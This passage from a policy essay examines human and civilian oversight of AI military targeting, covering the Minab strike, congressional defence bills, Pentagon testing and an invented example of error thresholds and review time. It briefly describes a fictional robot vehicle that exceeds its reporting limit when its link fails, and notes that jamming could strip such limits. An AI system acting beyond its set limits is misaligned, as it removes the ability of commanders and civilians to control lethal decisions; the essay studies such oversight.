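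Baker's explanation is plausible, but it is an argument rather than an investigator's finding, and he wrote it for a newspaper less than a month after the war began. Proving that AI played a part in the deaths would require the site's database entry, the date of its last change, the ranking the software gave the site, and the name of the officer who approved the strike. Without those records, AI's role remains an allegation.

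Old information can also cause deadly mistakes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA, working partly from outdated maps, mistook it for a Yugoslav military building. Software that speeds up targeting could lead to more strikes based on such errors. If, for illustration, one in every 1,000 entries on a target list were dangerously out of date, a campaign of 1,000 strikes would hit one such site on average and a campaign of 13,000 would hit thirteen, unless staff found the errors first.

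If Baker is right, many people share responsibility for Minab. Intelligence staff maintain target lists, commanders decide how much checking to do, and civilians had told the department that speed mattered most. Hegseth's January strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement on testing, contracting or hiring. Officers would have been best placed to warn that a faster campaign needed a more accurate target list. In judging Minab, whether anyone gave that warning and whether a civilian heard it matter as much as the software does.

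### The September hearing and the Senate's rules

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said that human approval may not be enough to keep control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning bears directly on the Pentagon's assurance that a human operator has always been in the loop. An officer shown a ten-year-old entry listing a site as a military compound could approve a strike carefully and in good faith and still destroy a school.

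The Senate Armed Services Committee had already written rules in June, as part of its draft of the annual defence authorisation act. Arms Control Today sets out what the draft would require of the systems it covers:

- an operator can supervise the system, intervene and shut it down
- a fail-safe lets people take manual control
- the people in charge receive enough data to monitor it
- the system keeps records of the data and logic it used to select targets

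The department would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Of all these provisions, this record would help an investigator most after a strike like Minab. Much of the provisions' effect depends on whether the final text covers targeting software such as Maven, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons largely leaves out.

The committee that wrote these rules also endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. Its Republican majority accepted text that mostly followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The text's protections against surveillance of Americans are less specific than those in rival Democratic proposals. A limit on such surveillance was one of the two over which Anthropic lost its Pentagon business.

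Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former navy combat pilot, supplied other parts of the text. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe his amendment as a requirement of "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. It would put the 2023 directive into law, so that the Pentagon could not drop its central requirement when rewriting the directive on Trump's orders. But the law would keep the directive's vague standard of "appropriate" human judgment. An officer with ultimate responsibility might still have approved the strike on Minab, though the amendment would make it harder for anyone involved to claim afterwards that the machine made the decision.

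The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it, although it contained his amendment. He objected to its cost of $1.15 trillion and to the administration's secrecy, and said Trump had defied Congress by going to war with Iran. "We cannot write them another blank check," he said. A rule about AI can only govern how the forces choose targets after a president has decided to fight, and Kelly thought Congress had already lost its say over that decision.

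The House committee approved its own version of the defence authorisation act in early June, after what Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) called politically charged debates about the Iran war. By 15 October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's version was still the committee's text, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A week later the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, asked legislators to include robust safeguards in the act in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. In November *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the separate spending bill, still cited the authorisation act by its Senate number, S. 4784, which suggests that the two chambers had not agreed on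 a final text. If Congress does not pass the act before its term ends in early January, the bill lapses and the next Congress has to start again.

Legislators also have milder tools. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets both bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate's version requires many reports and restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. In Feaver's terms, the reports are police patrols and the travel limits are a small punishment. These measures can make a department answer questions, but a report on targeting software is useful only if the staff who read it understand it.

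### The accountability office and the testers

An October report by the Government Accountability Office examined how closely the Pentagon follows its own guidelines on responsible AI. Officials said that projects with AI capabilities do not always adhere closely to the guidelines, Eisner (2026) wrote for NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Three of the projects surveyed included weapons that see through camouflage or recognise targets.

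The finding is believable because it came from officials who had little to gain by admitting it. But "not always" could describe a missing form or a weapon that nobody tested properly. The department's principles set no performance figures, so an auditor can use them to check whether a project team took the recommended steps, but not whether the weapon is accurate enough. The survey also does not establish what happened with Maven in Iran, which would require examining the campaign's records.

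Testers could supply some of the missing figures, but they are losing resources. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's office of operational testing to confirm that AI systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. If Congress passed the new duty and accepted the cut, the office would have few people left to carry out the required tests.

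The department requires its offices to adopt new frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of their release, which makes testing harder. On 1 May, after the dispute with Anthropic, it raised the number of companies cleared to supply such models for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it did not expand its testing staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to match. Trump's June memorandum listed assurance, meaning confidence that AI is reliable and controllable, among its four main aims, but did not name an office to provide it or fund it.

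Kane and Chaudhry think the barriers that Hegseth removed were long overdue for removal, but they worry that officers will stop using models whose weaknesses nobody has mapped. Their case for caution relies partly on the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. This is weak evidence about targeting, because the benchmark dates from 2025 and its short questions are unlike the work of ranking sites from intelligence that Maven supplies. The department's own record gives them a better argument. The department had set a July deadline for showing that its main AI projects worked, and by mid-August it had missed the deadline without saying where the projects stood.

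### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth told junior officers and enlisted leaders at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, that he would create a four-star command for drones and robots. He had been expanding this part of the department all year. In April he had told a House committee that he would soon announce a smaller autonomous warfare command beneath an existing one. The budget request unveiled at the same time sought about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from about $226 million, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. In June a Department of Defense memorandum, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, put the group and the counter-drone task force under one director.

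Hegseth's case for the new command begins with Ukraine. He said that no single type of drone wins wars and that Ukraine shows the need for a system built to adapt quickly (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants the people who fight, the engineers and the companies to work together, with money and decisions closer to front-line units. Turse quotes his complaint that "the pace of war is changing faster than the processes to support it." Cheap drones can also force an enemy to spend far more on defence than the attacker spends. These are serious reasons, drawn from officers' experience in a war where both sides constantly change their drones and jammers. The department says its existing drone programme had already sent thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for the Iran campaign (*Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*, 2026, a repost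 of the department's own announcement).

A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Hegseth put Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, in charge of it with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. According to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), they plan to measure success by how quickly a unit with a problem receives a working solution, and they warn that "urgency does not excuse imprecision." Departments tend to get more of what they measure, though, and speed of delivery is easier to measure than precision.

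The Autonomous Warfare Command would have "service-like authorities", meaning powers over money, people and purchasing that normally belong to the army, navy and air force. Special Operations Command, which directs elite units such as the SEALs, has had similar powers since Congress created it in the 1980s. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service would set up a component of the new command.

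The arrangement would shorten the path from a soldier's request to a new weapon. It would also let the same organisation buy an autonomous weapon and judge its performance. Kistiakowsky similarly worried in 1960 that Strategic Air Command's own planning could be used to justify more weapons.

Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, went further, telling Turse that the purpose of the command was to cut out oversight by deploying untested weapons in combat. Hegseth had suggested testing weapons on the battlefield whenever feasible, but combining purchasing with operations does not in itself end testing. Combat can also expose faults that a test range would miss, such as a drone's failure under enemy jamming. For weapons that need the senior review, battlefield trials could not replace the tests required beforehand unless the deputy secretary waived the review.

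Congress has a part in the decision because, according to Vincent, a new combatant command of this kind requires a statute. The Senate committee's own draft act would create a robotics and autonomous systems command, so legislators may well agree with Hegseth on the main point. His deputies have prepared for the possibility that they won't. A memo of 30 November set these deadlines:

| Date | What Project Agincourt is to do |
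|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and have the services create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's purchasing and service-like powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Have the command ready for its first operations |

The memo adds that if Congress does not pass legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." This could be ordinary administration, since a defence secretary may delegate powers he already has. It would become a problem for civilian control if he used delegation to build an organisation Congress had declined to authorise. The dispute would then be between two civilian authorities, and the officer commanding the organisation would have to decide how to answer a congressional committee that asked whose orders he was following.

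### Project Meridian

Hegseth also commissioned a study of future warfare, Project Meridian, which the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, is overseeing. Its co-directors are Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives. They have 120 days, until 28 January 2027, to identify the capabilities the United States needs to dominate a future battlefield. The department has promised a public report with a classified annex.

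Turse reports that the four-paragraph memorandum that set up the study names artificial intelligence, robotics and directed-energy weapons among the priorities. He calls the arrangement a source of "innumerable conflicts of interest", because it puts suppliers in charge of planning what the military will need. His sources include anonymous former officials, and the article is openly hostile to Hegseth. But the conflict of interest does not depend on those sources, because Anduril makes autonomous weapons and its co-founder will help advise the government on whether to buy more of them.

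Technology executives held a similar role on the national commission on AI that Eric Schmidt led. But Congress created that commission and chose most of its members, whereas the defence secretary set up Meridian by himself. None of Meridian's three directors is an officer, so the people who would have to fight with these weapons will at most advise the directors. Because Meridian's report will be public, officers and legislators will at least be able to compare its recommendations with what Musk's and Luckey's companies sell.

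### The dismissals

Officers who might question any of this have seen many of their superiors lose their jobs. In February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hegseth removed the head of the navy at the same time, and moved to replace the senior uniformed lawyers of the army, navy and air force, whose departments advise commanders on the law of targeting. By September 2026 Hegseth had fired dozens of generals and admirals. The New York Times' *‘No beardos, No weirdos, No wimps’* (2026) reports that he defended those decisions in a speech at Quantico. Associated Press' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* (2026) reports that he announced a 20 percent cut in the number of generals in the same speech.

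Presidents have the right to remove a commander, as Truman did with MacArthur. A secretary who thinks the forces have too many generals may reduce their number, and one who wants faster work on drones may promote officers who agree. Feaver's theory suggests that civilians who never punish officers will find them harder to direct. The administration's supporters can add that voters elected Trump after he promised to change the military's leadership and culture.

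Some of the dismissals look more like what Huntington called subjective control, which ties the military to the values of one civilian group. Field reports that Hegseth has linked his changes to ending diversity programmes and that some lawmakers regard the dismissals of top officers as politically motivated. Hegseth says the programmes were the political intrusion and that he is returning the forces' focus to fighting. Huntington might have had some sympathy with that, since he objected to making the military mirror civilian society. But officers who ran those programmes were carrying out the lawful policy of an earlier government. If their successors learn that obeying one administration can end a career under the next, they have a reason to consider which party will be in power before they obey or advise, which objective control was meant to prevent.

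The dismissals have to be judged one by one, and the reasons for them matter more than their number. Dismissing a commander who had run a campaign badly, or closing a post the forces did not need, would be ordinary civilian direction, while dismissing a competent officer for his presumed politics would be subjective control. Hegseth has often given little public reason beyond a loss of confidence, which makes it difficult to tell which kind of dismissal has occurred. In *Reshaping Defense*, a CSIS analysis, Cancian (2026) includes Hegseth's plans for managing senior officers among seven initiatives that face a long process, some with support from both parties and some with opposition.

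The effect on candid advice is even harder to establish, because private advice is secret and an officer who keeps quiet leaves no record. Hegseth's removal of Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, in August 2025 gives reason for concern. It came two months after a leaked early assessment by the agency had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. The Pentagon did not say that the assessment was the reason, but other officers could reasonably suspect that it was, as many did when Shinseki retired after giving his troop estimate for Iraq.

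The fear of punishment that deters shirking can also stop an officer from reporting that a target list is out of date or that a new model needs more testing, if he thinks his superiors will treat bad news as resistance. A former official who spoke to Turse also doubted that the purges would overcome the institutional inertia facing Hegseth's new projects, so the department could hear fewer honest warnings without becoming much more obedient. When the Senate considers the first head of the Autonomous Warfare Command, senators could ask the nominee under oath what testing he would refuse to skip and whether he has ever told Hegseth so.

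## Who should set the limits of an AI targeting system

Numbers make it easier to think about how to choose the score at which a targeting program proposes a strike. The following example is invented.

A headquarters uses a program that proposes targets for people to approve. At a low threshold, it proposes 800 targets a day, of which 760 (95 percent) are correct and 40 are wrong. At a higher threshold, it proposes 600, of which 594 (99 percent) are correct and 6 are wrong. The higher threshold avoids 34 wrong proposals a day but misses 166 valid targets.

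Moving from the strict setting to the loose one adds 200 targets, 34 of which are wrong. An officer can truthfully tell a minister either that the loose setting is 95 percent accurate or that about one in six of the extra targets is a mistake. The second figure describes the choice better, because either setting would produce the other 600 targets.

Ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts have a combined 4,800 minutes a day, or 6 minutes per target at the loose setting and 8 at the strict one. If the program proposed 8,000 targets a day, they would have 36 seconds for each and, at 95 percent accuracy, 400 wrong targets to find. The headquarters would need 100 reviewers to get back to 6 minutes per target.

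The program's accuracy can change even if nobody changes the threshold. Suppose that after a month of strikes only half as many valid targets remain, while the program still makes 40 mistakes a day. It then proposes 420 targets a day, of which 380 are right, and its accuracy has fallen to about 90 percent. A limit on the share of proposed targets that are wrong would guard against this drop, provided somebody kept measuring that share, but a limit written as a score would not.

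### Dividing the decisions

Testers, commanders and civilians each have something to settle about every part of the example.

| Question | Testers measure | Commanders judge | Civilians choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many errors? | The share of wrong targets at each threshold | Whether the enemy and terrain resemble the test | The largest share to accept |
| What does a stricter setting cost? | How many valid targets it misses | What harm those targets could do | How much extra danger to accept for fewer errors |
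| Who else may die? | How well the software estimates the number of people nearby | Whether a delay or a smaller weapon would spare them | How many bystander deaths to risk for each kind of target |
| How long should a check take? | How many errors reviewers catch in a given time | How many reviewers the headquarters can spare | The shortest check to allow |
| May the system act without asking? | How often it keeps to its limits when the link fails | When the enemy is likely to cut the link | Where, for how long and on whose authority |

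Commanders need their own column because the importance of the 166 valid targets depends on what they are. If they are rocket launchers firing at a city, leaving them alone for a day may kill more people than the 34 errors would. If they are empty warehouses, the strict setting does little harm. An officer can tell these cases apart, which a tester usually can't. But after he explains the difference, someone still has to decide how many mistaken deaths to accept in order to destroy the launchers. The officer's own soldiers may be among those in danger, so he knows more about the risk than the minister does but also has a reason to favour one answer.

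The error figures leave out bystanders who die in strikes on valid targets. If one bystander died for every ten valid strikes, 76 would die each day under the loose setting and about 59 under the strict one. These deaths would occur even if the program never misidentified a target. Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes software designed to reduce them by pausing an attack when it detects signs of civilians. Someone still has to decide which signs are enough to stop a strike.

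Testers can measure how review time affects accuracy. They could plant known mistakes in the target list and count how many of them reviewers catch in 6 minutes and in 36 seconds. They should also count the valid targets that reviewers reject, since the West Point cadets rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. A civilian could use both counts to set a minimum review time.

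The last row of the table raises the same problem as Eisenhower's decision to give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Advance authority is useful because the person who gave it may be out of reach, but that also means he may be unable to revoke it.

### The same headquarters under three theories

Suppose civilians accept errors in up to 5 percent of targets, and both settings meet that limit. Under Huntington's objective control, civilians would then leave the general to choose either threshold, reassign his reviewers and change these decisions as often as he liked. Some officers who admire Huntington would also let the general set the error limit, but Huntington left policy to civilians.

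Under Cohen's unequal dialogue, the defence secretary would question the general before approving any limit. The secretary would ask what the 166 targets are, how many of them could wait a day, and what a reviewer can learn in 36 seconds. The secretary would also seek out the views of an officer who disagreed. The secretary might approve exactly what the general wanted, but would ask again the following week, because the enemy would have adapted and the figures would have changed.

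In principal-agent terms, the risk is that the general wants more strikes than the civilians do, perhaps because his superiors count them. Auditors could investigate 300 strikes chosen at random. They would expect about 15 mistakes at the loose setting and about 3 at the strict one, so they could tell which setting the headquarters had used without understanding the program. They would need evidence of what each strike hit, which is hard to get in enemy territory. For the audits to deter the general, he would also have to expect a penalty for hiding a change to the setting.

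The three views differ when rockets start falling on the general's troops one evening and he switches from the strict setting to the loose one. Under objective control, that decision is his. Under unequal dialogue, the secretary expects him to call that night, because 34 more mistakes a day could turn an ally against the war. Under monitoring, the secretary lets him switch, then checks whether the rockets justified it and whether he switched back.

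Objective control does worst here, because the general stays within his limit and the civilians may never learn about the one in six. But its supporters fairly object that officers who expect an audit of every decision may put protecting themselves ahead of fighting the enemy. A secretary also cannot usefully discuss 800 targets a day, and audits find mistakes only after people have died. It therefore makes sense for civilians to question the general closely when they set the limit, and to leave him free to work within it. Audits can then show whether the limit held.

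### Command instead of control

Several recent proposals would give machines more freedom within limits that people set beforehand. Campaigners and diplomats have often asked for "meaningful human control", which usually means that an operator understands the system, can intervene and has time to do so. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that this standard fails in war, because an enemy can jam the link the operator depends on and waiting for a person gives up much of the speed that makes the system useful.

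They would treat the machine somewhat as Western armies treat a junior officer under "mission command", a practice that began in Prussia. The commander states the purpose, the result he wants and the risk he will accept, and the subordinate works out how to achieve it. In the example, the general would give the program his aim and its error limit instead of having people check 800 targets.

Their example is a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to notify him, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 percent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when he later learns of it.

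A good human ambulance driver would probably have done the same, but this behavior would be alarming in a targeting program. If the program could exceed its error limit whenever it lost contact, an enemy could remove the limit by jamming the radio. The gap was in the commander's order, which covered when the vehicle should report but not what it should do if it couldn't. Somebody has to decide in advance which limits still apply when the link fails, and civilians should make that decision for limits on killing. Hepworth and colleagues would also let a machine divide its task and pass the parts to other machines, so the limits would have to apply to every part.

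Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, makes a military case for a similar idea. He accepts that an AI agent cannot answer for what it does, and concludes that the commander must own every authority and every risk. He wants commanders to certify agents task by task, because the agents' abilities are uneven. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols's own experience comes from running dozens of agents as a hobby, under conditions very different from war. His point about uneven ability still holds, so a program certified to find tanks needs a separate test before it looks for people. Making the commander own the risk establishes who is to blame afterwards, but leaves open how much risk the country should run.

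In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano worry that software decides which options reach a commander. They think that approving only the final strike comes too late and that approving every earlier step would be too slow, so they would build the commander's intent and the government's policy limits into the program as weights. The weights would hold steady the things that should change slowly, such as the purpose of the operation, and would strengthen or damp the program's quick reactions to events.

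This puts the limits where they can affect the whole process. But Annett and Giordano report no test of the scheme, and a minister can't interpret a set of weights, so whoever tuned them would be making policy out of the minister's sight. The minister could still set a required result, such as a maximum error rate, and have testers confirm that the tuned program met it.

### Approval before use

Rules of engagement are the obvious place for such limits, and Carol Kuntz has proposed that defence secretaries approve targeting algorithms as part of them. In *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research suggest what the rules could contain for any country's forces. Existing rules set thresholds for identifying a target. New ones could confine a system to a marked area or require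 it to contact a person after a set time. They could also require a person to confirm each lethal attack, and a higher authority to permit exceptions, such as when a drone swarm approaches a warship.

Persi Paoli and Afina also doubt that AI leaves nobody responsible, since armed forces already delegate authority step by step from political leaders down to the operator. This is less true of the threshold than of the decision to fire, because an engineer or a staff officer may set the threshold without anyone treating it as a decision. Rules that specified the threshold and who may change it would make clear who is responsible for it.

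In the United States, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* comes closest to requiring this. The bill covers software that recommends targets, most of which Directive 3000.09 leaves out of its review. Before forces could use such software in operations, it would need realistic tests, a record of its limitations and the ways it fails, and then a senior official's written approval. Each application would also need an identified person, or chain of people, with the authority and practical ability to stop it.

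Under the bill, the approving official could be an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, so one officer could approve the software without any civilian's agreement. The bill's conditions for approval do not include a maximum error rate, so an official could approve a program without saying how many mistakes he had accepted.

The bill by Senators Coons and Reed, on which the Senate committee based its text, would require a manual override until AI systems reach a reliability "comparable to manned systems" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, 2026). Testers could apply this standard, but it compares error rates and ignores the number of targets. Suppose human analysts are also right 95 percent of the time but can propose only 80 targets a day. They would make 4 mistakes a day, while the equally reliable program would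 make 40 because it proposes 800 targets. Civilians would need to limit the total number of mistakes as well as the rate.

The committee's draft would in effect bar the military from using AI to apply lethal force without "appropriate" human judgment, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Neither threshold in the example clearly breaks that rule, and a 36-second check might not either.

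The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* is more exact. For five years, it would require anyone using such a system to verify each target against a source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Tom Barrett, introduced it in July, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

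Requiring a second source would catch many of the model's own mistakes, but it might not have saved the school in Minab. If Kevin Baker's account is right, the cause was an outdated record, and a record people typed into a database years earlier could count as the second source. The rule would work better if the second source also had to be recent and independent of the first.

### Tests and records

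Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, want AI researchers to help set performance thresholds because a model's results depend on where it is tested. A weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may do worse in the tropics, and nobody would know until it was used there. A score of 95 percent would apply only to the place and enemy in the test, so a commander who uses the system elsewhere needs a new figure.

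One proposal would have a standing international forum write and revise standards for AI weapons, while each government tests its weapons with its own staff. Its proponents think states could agree on standards without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. Rival states may take years to agree, but one country could adopt such standards for itself.

The testers also need money and independence from the people who want the weapon. The Pentagon's testing office may lose funding. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's draft would put a four-star general in charge of the robotic warfare command. The command's proposed duties include doctrine, according to Arms Control Today. A general whose success depends on these systems should not be the main source of information on their error rates.

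Congress would learn more under Gillibrand's bill than it does now. The secretary would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first use of each category of high-consequence software, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The notice would summarise the tests and identify the accountable decision-makers. Legislators would not gain a veto, but they could ask about a program before a war made it harder to do so.

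Records of how a system is used matter as much as records of its approval. Persi Paoli and Afina suggest that operations rooms keep a logbook of all orders concerning AI systems, in addition to the records each system generates automatically. If the general loosened the threshold on the evening of the rocket attack, the logbook would show the time and his name. An investigator could then connect a mistaken strike the next morning with the decision that made it more likely.

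### Speed, secrecy, politics and ignorance

The objection that civilian limits slow the forces down is strongest in missile defence, which the House bill exempts. Most targets are buildings, and a strike on a site that has stood for ten years can usually wait another 6 minutes. Limits that civilians set before the fighting add no time to any one strike. Review does take time, and a headquarters that cannot find 100 reviewers for 8,000 targets must strike fewer targets or check them less well. Civilians should know when it faces that choice. Under the House bill, the Pentagon would have to report within a year how far the new requirements had prevented or delayed the use of force, which would give both sides some evidence.

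An enemy would gain little from learning that the error limit was 5 percent or which under secretary had approved it. The limit on bystander deaths is more sensitive, because an enemy who knew that attackers would risk three deaths could keep four civilians beside every launcher. A government could therefore publish the error limit and the names of the offices that set and test it, and show the bystander limit to legislators in private. Persi Paoli and Afina suggest a similar compromise for doctrine on AI, in which states keep the full text secret and release a short unclassified summary.

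Political interference is a more serious worry. A defense secretary might loosen the threshold to look tough before an election, or tighten it in the middle of a battle after one bad headline. Presidents and secretaries have already both loosened and tightened the rules for counterterrorism strikes. Civilians have the authority to do this, so the best protection is to make them do it openly. They could set general limits instead of picking targets, put those limits in writing before operations begin, and attach the commander's advice so Congress could compare the two.

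A commander who distrusts the program may sensibly be stricter than his limit requires, but he should report that he is doing so. In Feaver's terms, a general who quietly gave up 166 targets that the president wanted hit would be shirking, as would one who quietly used the loose setting against orders. Reporting takes some courage after the dismissals of 2025 and 2026. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* would let operators raise concerns about a weapon's reliability "without fear of reprisal". Such a rule can protect a sergeant better than a general, whom the president may remove without giving a reason.

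The civilians who set the limits will know less about war than the officers they check, and less about the software than its makers. They can still ask for much of what they need without either kind of knowledge, including the share of errors among the extra targets, the number of planted mistakes that reviewers caught, and the results of a random audit. But they may not know to ask for these things, and an officer who wants the loose setting has no reason to volunteer the one-in-six error rate.

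Civilians therefore need technical staff who do not work for the headquarters. Coons and Reed have proposed a working group on autonomy and AI inside the Pentagon to support senior reviewers. This would help the secretary more than it would help Congress. The armed services committees could hire a few analysts of their own, with clearance to see the test data. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist, found in 1960 that the nuclear planners' calculations depended on judgement. To do so, he needed access to their headquarters and the president's backing more than experience of flying bombers.

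Officers can lose their advantage in knowledge too. Kelly's bill would require regular tests of whether operators can still identify targets by hand, so that they could fight if the software failed. The same skill helps a reviewer notice that a proposed target is wrong, instead of accepting it out of automation bias. A reviewer who has lost that skill knows little more than a minister about whether a building is a barracks or a school, so the minister has no good reason to defer to his approval.
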